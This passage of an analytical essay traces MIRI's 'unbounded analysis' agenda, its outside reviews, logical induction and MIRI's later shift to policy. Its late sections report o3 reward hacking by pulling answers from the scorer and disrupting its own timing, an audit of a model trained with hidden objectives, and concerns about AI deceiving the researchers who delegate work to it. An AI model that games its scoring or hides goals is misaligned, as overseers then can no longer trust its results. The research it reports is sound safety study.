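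Cannell thought developers could address both problems by building realistic virtual worlds and keeping the AIs from knowing they were in one. Soares endorsed a reply from a third commenter, Eli Sennesh, that developers need safety guarantees that stay strong when a system gets more resources. These are serious objections to relying on tests alone, but they do not show that unbounded analysis can supply the guarantees.

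The same disagreement came up in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer doubted that a paper about logical systems reasoning about themselves mattered for safety, because real AI agents would rely mostly on heuristics. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work very well either. He added that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. If a machine predicts whether it will press a button and then does the opposite, the prediction will be wrong whether the machine reached it by proof or by rule of thumb.

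This is a good reason not to dismiss the problem just because real systems use heuristics. But Soares also agreed with a reviewer that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulties that arise with logical proof, since humans mostly manage to trust themselves.

Another reviewer raised the converse problem, that a good ideal may have bad approximations. One of the papers described a reasoner whose probabilities for mathematical statements respect the logical relations between them in the long run. This guarantee doesn't cover how the reasoner behaves with limited computing time. The reviewer noted that a reasoner stopped early could be certain of something it had not proved and still meet the guarantee, as long as it would have corrected the mistake with more time.

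Soares thought he and the reviewers largely agreed on whether people would, by default, have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, but disagreed on how hard alignment would be without it and on whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Examples from the history of engineering don't settle either disagreement.

### Two ways an unbounded analysis goes wrong

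Yudkowsky warns that a researcher using the method can remove the hard part of a problem or hide it in an undefined term. His examples make both warnings easier to follow.

The first example concerns an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. A researcher could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly and checks everything it would do. But a computer must be larger than any computer it simulates exactly, so this agent could approve only successors weaker than itself. The assumption removes the interesting part of the problem, which is how to trust something more capable. *Unbounded analysis* recommends making whatever was removed a new requirement. Here, the agent must approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing exactly what it will do. MIRI then studied agents that search without limit for logical proofs about their successors, and found that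 it still did not know how to build one that met the requirement. Yudkowsky grants that some of the remaining difficulty may come from using logic, and invites anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning would remove it.

The other example concerns an agent that can damage its own hardware, perhaps by dropping an anvil on its head. AIXI can't represent this possibility, because its definition keeps the agent separate from its environment. A researcher might write that the agent maximises its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of everything its actions do to the agent itself. But nobody could turn this formula into a program, even for an unlimited computer, because nobody has explained how to calculate R.

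These warnings make the method more disciplined. They also partly answer Sotala, since a researcher who lists what the idealisation left out may notice that the important part is on the list. But they depend heavily on judgement. Without running code, a researcher has to spot an undefined term unaided, and may not notice that the whole problem exists only because of the assumptions.

### Bounded optimality

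One alternative is to put the limits on computing into the ideal itself. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, criticised the usual practice of designing programs that would eventually make the right choice and then trying to speed them up. A chess program designed this way finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Russell and Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality* instead. Let M be a machine, and let V(p, M, E) measure how well program p does when M runs it in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. It may still make a bad move in some positions, as long as no other program does better overall. They showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines, and used an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also defined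 a weaker standard, which only requires a program to do as well as the best program would on a machine slower by some constant factor.

Russell and Subramanian partly agree with Soares. They think John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was probably right that a young field should first work out what programs can do in principle. But they suspect that the resulting designs may be poor starting points for practical ones. Chess is evidence against that suspicion, since Deep Blue kept Shannon's tree and minimax rule.

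A result from game theory supports them. Suppose two perfect reasoners know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. Both will betray in round 100, because neither can be punished afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that largely cooperative play can be stable if both players have limited memory. In the simplest case, a player with too little memory to count to 100 can't plan a betrayal for the last round. Limited players can therefore do well where ideal ones do badly, so Soares's 2016 reply, that an approximation to something unworkable probably won't work well, is not a general law.

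Soares preferred to start from Solomonoff induction and work towards practical algorithms. When a reviewer complained that one of MIRI's algorithms took exponential time, he replied that this was progress, because the existing ideals were uncomputable.

Bounded optimality competes with unbounded analysis as a theory of good reasoning, but it does not replace the part of his programme concerned with specifying the goal. Its definition takes V as given, so a designer who wants a machine to make diamonds still has to specify how V measures the amount of diamond in the world.

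### Is alignment enough like chess?

Shannon's calculation of perfect play works because chess has exact rules that settle the score of every finished game. Poe could not explain how a machine might choose a move, but he could have recognised checkmate. But there is no agreed way to score the outcomes of a powerful AI's actions. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. It achieves the goal as stated, but its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad" and have no precise definition of that phrase.

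The diamond example avoids part of this difficulty by using a goal that can be defined clearly in physical terms. MIRI's work on how a machine could represent such a goal therefore resembles chess more than the problem of specifying human values does. Soares said in 2014 that formalising human interests was far from solved and not yet a very technical problem.

Soares answers the disanalogy by saying that finding a precise statement is part of the work. Until researchers have a formal understanding of a problem, he writes in MIRI's essay, "we can't be quite sure what the problem is". If so, Turing and Kolmogorov are better precedents than Shannon, because they turned vague ideas about procedure and chance into definitions. But they could check their definitions against many cases people already agreed on. Everyone accepted that long division is a mechanical procedure and that a fair die shows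 a six one time in six. For AI, Soares could point to some clear cases, such as that curing cancer is better than turning everything into paperclips, but people disagree about many of the cases in between.

Mistakes in chess also do little harm. After Deep Blue's defeat in 1996, IBM could improve it and try again. The history of chess can therefore support the readiness claim but can't test the safety claim, because no one ever needed a chess program to work the first time.

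## What has happened since to the research the argument defended?

MIRI has found unbounded solutions to a few of the problems Soares had in mind, but nobody appears to have turned any of them into a practical method. The most capable AI systems came from a different kind of research, and MIRI now puts policy and public communication first.

### Logical induction

MIRI's clearest success is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in ordinary probability theory, which doesn't cover uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. For example, a person can know that a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing which digit that is. Observing the world wouldn't help, since the person only needs to calculate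 for longer.

Probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic every statement implies that it is a 7, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who followed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. This gap matters for safety because an AI often has to predict the behavior of programs, including its own, without running them first.

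Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Suppose a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the trader gains 20 cents without knowing what the statement means. Other traders exploit statistical patterns. If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 20 cents, a trader can profit by selling them until the price settles near 10 cents.

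A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. An efficient trader is one whose calculations take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Exploiting the market means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm runs alongside a theorem prover that slowly supplies proofs. On day n it does the following:

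1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Scale down their trades so that none of them can lose more than its budget.
3. Combine them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list.
4. Search for a set of prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the unproved statements turn out.

The combined trader's total gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, so none can.

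Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their trades gradually as prices change. For the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", no price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above. With gradual trading, the price ends up extremely close to 50 cents. The inductor can therefore handle the sort of paradox Soares described, in which a machine predicts its own action and then does the opposite.

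In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares explained how logical induction came about. MIRI had one simple algorithm that respected logical relationships between statements and another that learned statistical patterns, and was surprised that the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to achieve both at once. This is good evidence that unbounded analysis can uncover something new, because the conflict appeared only when researchers tried to write down complete algorithms.

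Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to run the algorithm. Step 4 is a brute-force search that checks each set of prices against every possible combination of truth values, and 100 independent statements have about 10³⁰ combinations. Users also can't calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a formula gave the day by which the price of any provable statement must have passed any chosen level below $1. One could then test whether a statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price had passed each level by the given day. Eventually, either the search would find a proof or the price would fail a check, because the price of an unprovable statement never settles at $1. But no procedure can decide provability in general, so no computer could calculate such a formula.

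The algorithm also can't focus on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. And it doesn't solve the agenda's puzzle about how a program can evaluate actions it won't take. Once the theorem prover has disproved a statement, the statement's probability falls to zero, and nothing guarantees sensible answers about what would have followed if it had been true.

### Has anyone scaled the results down?

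Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would follow the example of Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. Soares went further in the announcement, writing that Solomonoff induction "gave rise to" practical methods of combining predictors. That probably overstates its influence. Boosting, one of the best-known of these methods, came from learning theorists asking in the late 1980s whether many predictors that are slightly better than chance can be combined into an accurate one.

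In comments that Soares published with his 2016 reply to reviewers, Yudkowsky expected work on one safety problem, an AI's off switch, to progress in three stages. Researchers would recognise the problem, then solve it in unbounded form, and "much later" find a version that works with real machine learning. Logical induction reached the second stage in 2016. Ten years later, it appears to have led to no method in practical use.

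Reflective oracles, another MIRI result, address a flaw in AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Agents with such an oracle can model worlds that contain agents like themselves. No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, so it is an ideal, like AIXI, and is further from practice than logical induction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as a serious limitation that the resulting agent still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

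Other researchers are still developing the theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to define an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The team, mostly at Google, includes Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI. Like AIXI, their agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, but each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. Two similar agents take less information to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agent tends to expect others to resemble it. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and cooperates.

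This is progress on the puzzle about copies in MIRI's agenda, but MIRI would not accept the general rule behind it, which is to choose whichever action would be the best news. That rule can lead an agent to avoid a harmless act because it is a symptom of a disease, even though avoiding the act does not prevent the disease. Soares's list of MIRI's results includes a rule that handles both the copy and disease cases. Meulemans and colleagues think their theory is relevant to present-day AI models, which also predict both actions and observations, but they describe their agents as idealised.

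### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, to which Soares replied, was the most thorough outside assessment of this research. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

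Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000. Its reasons for giving anything included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and doubts about its own assessment.

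The outside academics in the review never assessed logical induction, which was one of the five results and turned out to be MIRI's strongest. It was unpublished and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person.

In 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and existing decision theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about an advanced AI if they couldn't describe how it worked in a way that gave them confidence in it. But he knew of no case where a complete theoretical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he allowed for alternatives. The alternative he found most promising was to train systems to reason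 in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already had, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful basic theory. His point about AIXI is fair, but Dewey's observation covered complete descriptions of AI systems in general, with AIXI and Solomonoff induction as prominent examples. Soares did not name any such description that had helped fix a problem in a real system.

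Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

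Developers now routinely train language models on human demonstrations and feedback, as Dewey expected. AI has also advanced through deep learning, and the advisers thought MIRI's work was least likely to help in that case. Their forecast about the work's relevance has held up well so far, but that doesn't settle whether training on human approval will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

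### MIRI changes course

MIRI had already begun to look beyond unbounded analysis. In *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described research that MIRI had started in 2017 alongside its older agenda. Engineers wrote software to test theoretical ideas, and MIRI kept most of the work private. Part of the aim was to replace gradient descent with something as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors.

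Soares called the purpose of both programmes "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He still thought that people could probably build general AI without it, as evolution had produced general intelligence without it, but he worried about the result. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want other things and use birth control to pursue them.

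Two years later, Soares judged that the newer programme had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said he didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. His judgement did not cover logical induction or the rest of the 2014 agenda, which MIRI continued to support. But in the newer programme, MIRI had spent about three years attempting the next step in the chess analogy, which is to use the concepts gained from theory to design a system people could build, and had not succeeded.

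In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI expressed more hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". In June 2024 the agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such work would produce significant results soon enough. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

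Lack of time is only part of Soares's reason. According to a footnote in the January announcement, he and Yudkowsky believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather researchers first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. In 2015 Soares had suggested that a small, well-funded team might find the missing concepts.

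Soares still holds that safety requires understanding, but he is no longer confident that unbounded analysis was a good way to act on that view. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that MIRI (2025) made the centre of its work that year. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training without understanding what they produce, and they call for an international halt. The chapter on how the companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*). A reviewer in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

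### What large language models show

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at leading AI companies and had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, though their developers had no theory of how the systems did it. Language models fit Soares's first class of problems, those with a score to maximise, so their success without such a theory need not refute the 2015 essay.

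A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Later stages of training use other scores, such as people's ratings of answers or whether a program passes its tests. Someone in 2015 could already have described how to get good scores with unlimited computing power, using Solomonoff induction for the first stage and AIXI for the later ones.

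Language models are therefore consistent with the readiness claim as Soares stated it, but they count against a stronger version, in which engineers need a principled account of each ability before they can produce it. Training on general scores produced the models' abilities in translation, legal reasoning and mathematical research. Nobody first wrote an unbounded program for any of these and then approximated it, and engineers did not derive the networks' designs from Solomonoff's method.

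Developers have also encountered the problem of the breakable box, in which a system gets a high score by interfering with the scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an example. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's program retrieved the correct answer from the scoring software, which had already worked it out, and disrupted the measurement of its own speed. A practical system had now shown the behaviour that Soares expected from an ideal score-maximiser.

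The diamond example is harder to assess. The brute-force procedure in Soares's essay did not show which part of a program represented carbon. A modern language model can explain what diamond is, discuss doubtful cases and translate between descriptions based on atoms and descriptions based on nuclei. Training has produced a usable concept of diamond without anyone solving the problem in theory, much as Kaj Sotala expected. But a system can know what diamond is without having the goal of making it. Training rewards high-scoring answers, so a system could instead learn to pursue high scores, or something else that accompanied them during training.

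### Looking for goals inside a network

If researchers could find a system's goals by examining its internal workings, they could check what training had produced. They can already find many concepts in these workings. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function. A neuron that responds to diamond would not complete Soares's program, though, because the program needs to measure how much diamond a predicted future contains. The neuron might respond to any text about diamonds, in which case a planner that tried to maximise its activity could succeed by producing a lot of such text.

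Finding a goal means showing that a representation guides what the system does. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this for a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and by changing those channels they could partly control where the network went. They also found that the network had more than one goal, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

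Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something closer to a safety check in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of interpretability, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. These results are encouraging, but the maze network's goal was a place on a small grid, and the auditors knew there was something to find. Nobody has yet shown that a large model has no goals other than those its developers intended.

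### Delegating alignment research

One of Soares's filters kept only problems that people could not safely hand to a machine. Two studies from August 2026 test how much of alignment research passes that filter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

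Soares and Fallenstein would not have expected machines to be so useful here so early. But each fault came with a measurement, which gave the agents a score to improve, and somebody first had to decide what counted as deception and how to detect it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied work without such a score. They asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score about five points above or below 50%, so the differences between models may be largely due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that models have become better judges of safety research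 as their general abilities have improved.

Both studies measured competence, but Soares and Fallenstein objected to delegation because an AI might have a reason to deceive the people relying on it. A model that judged proposals as well as the experts would remove the practical obstacle to delegation, but it would not address their objection, because a skilled judge could also recommend the wrong proposal on purpose.
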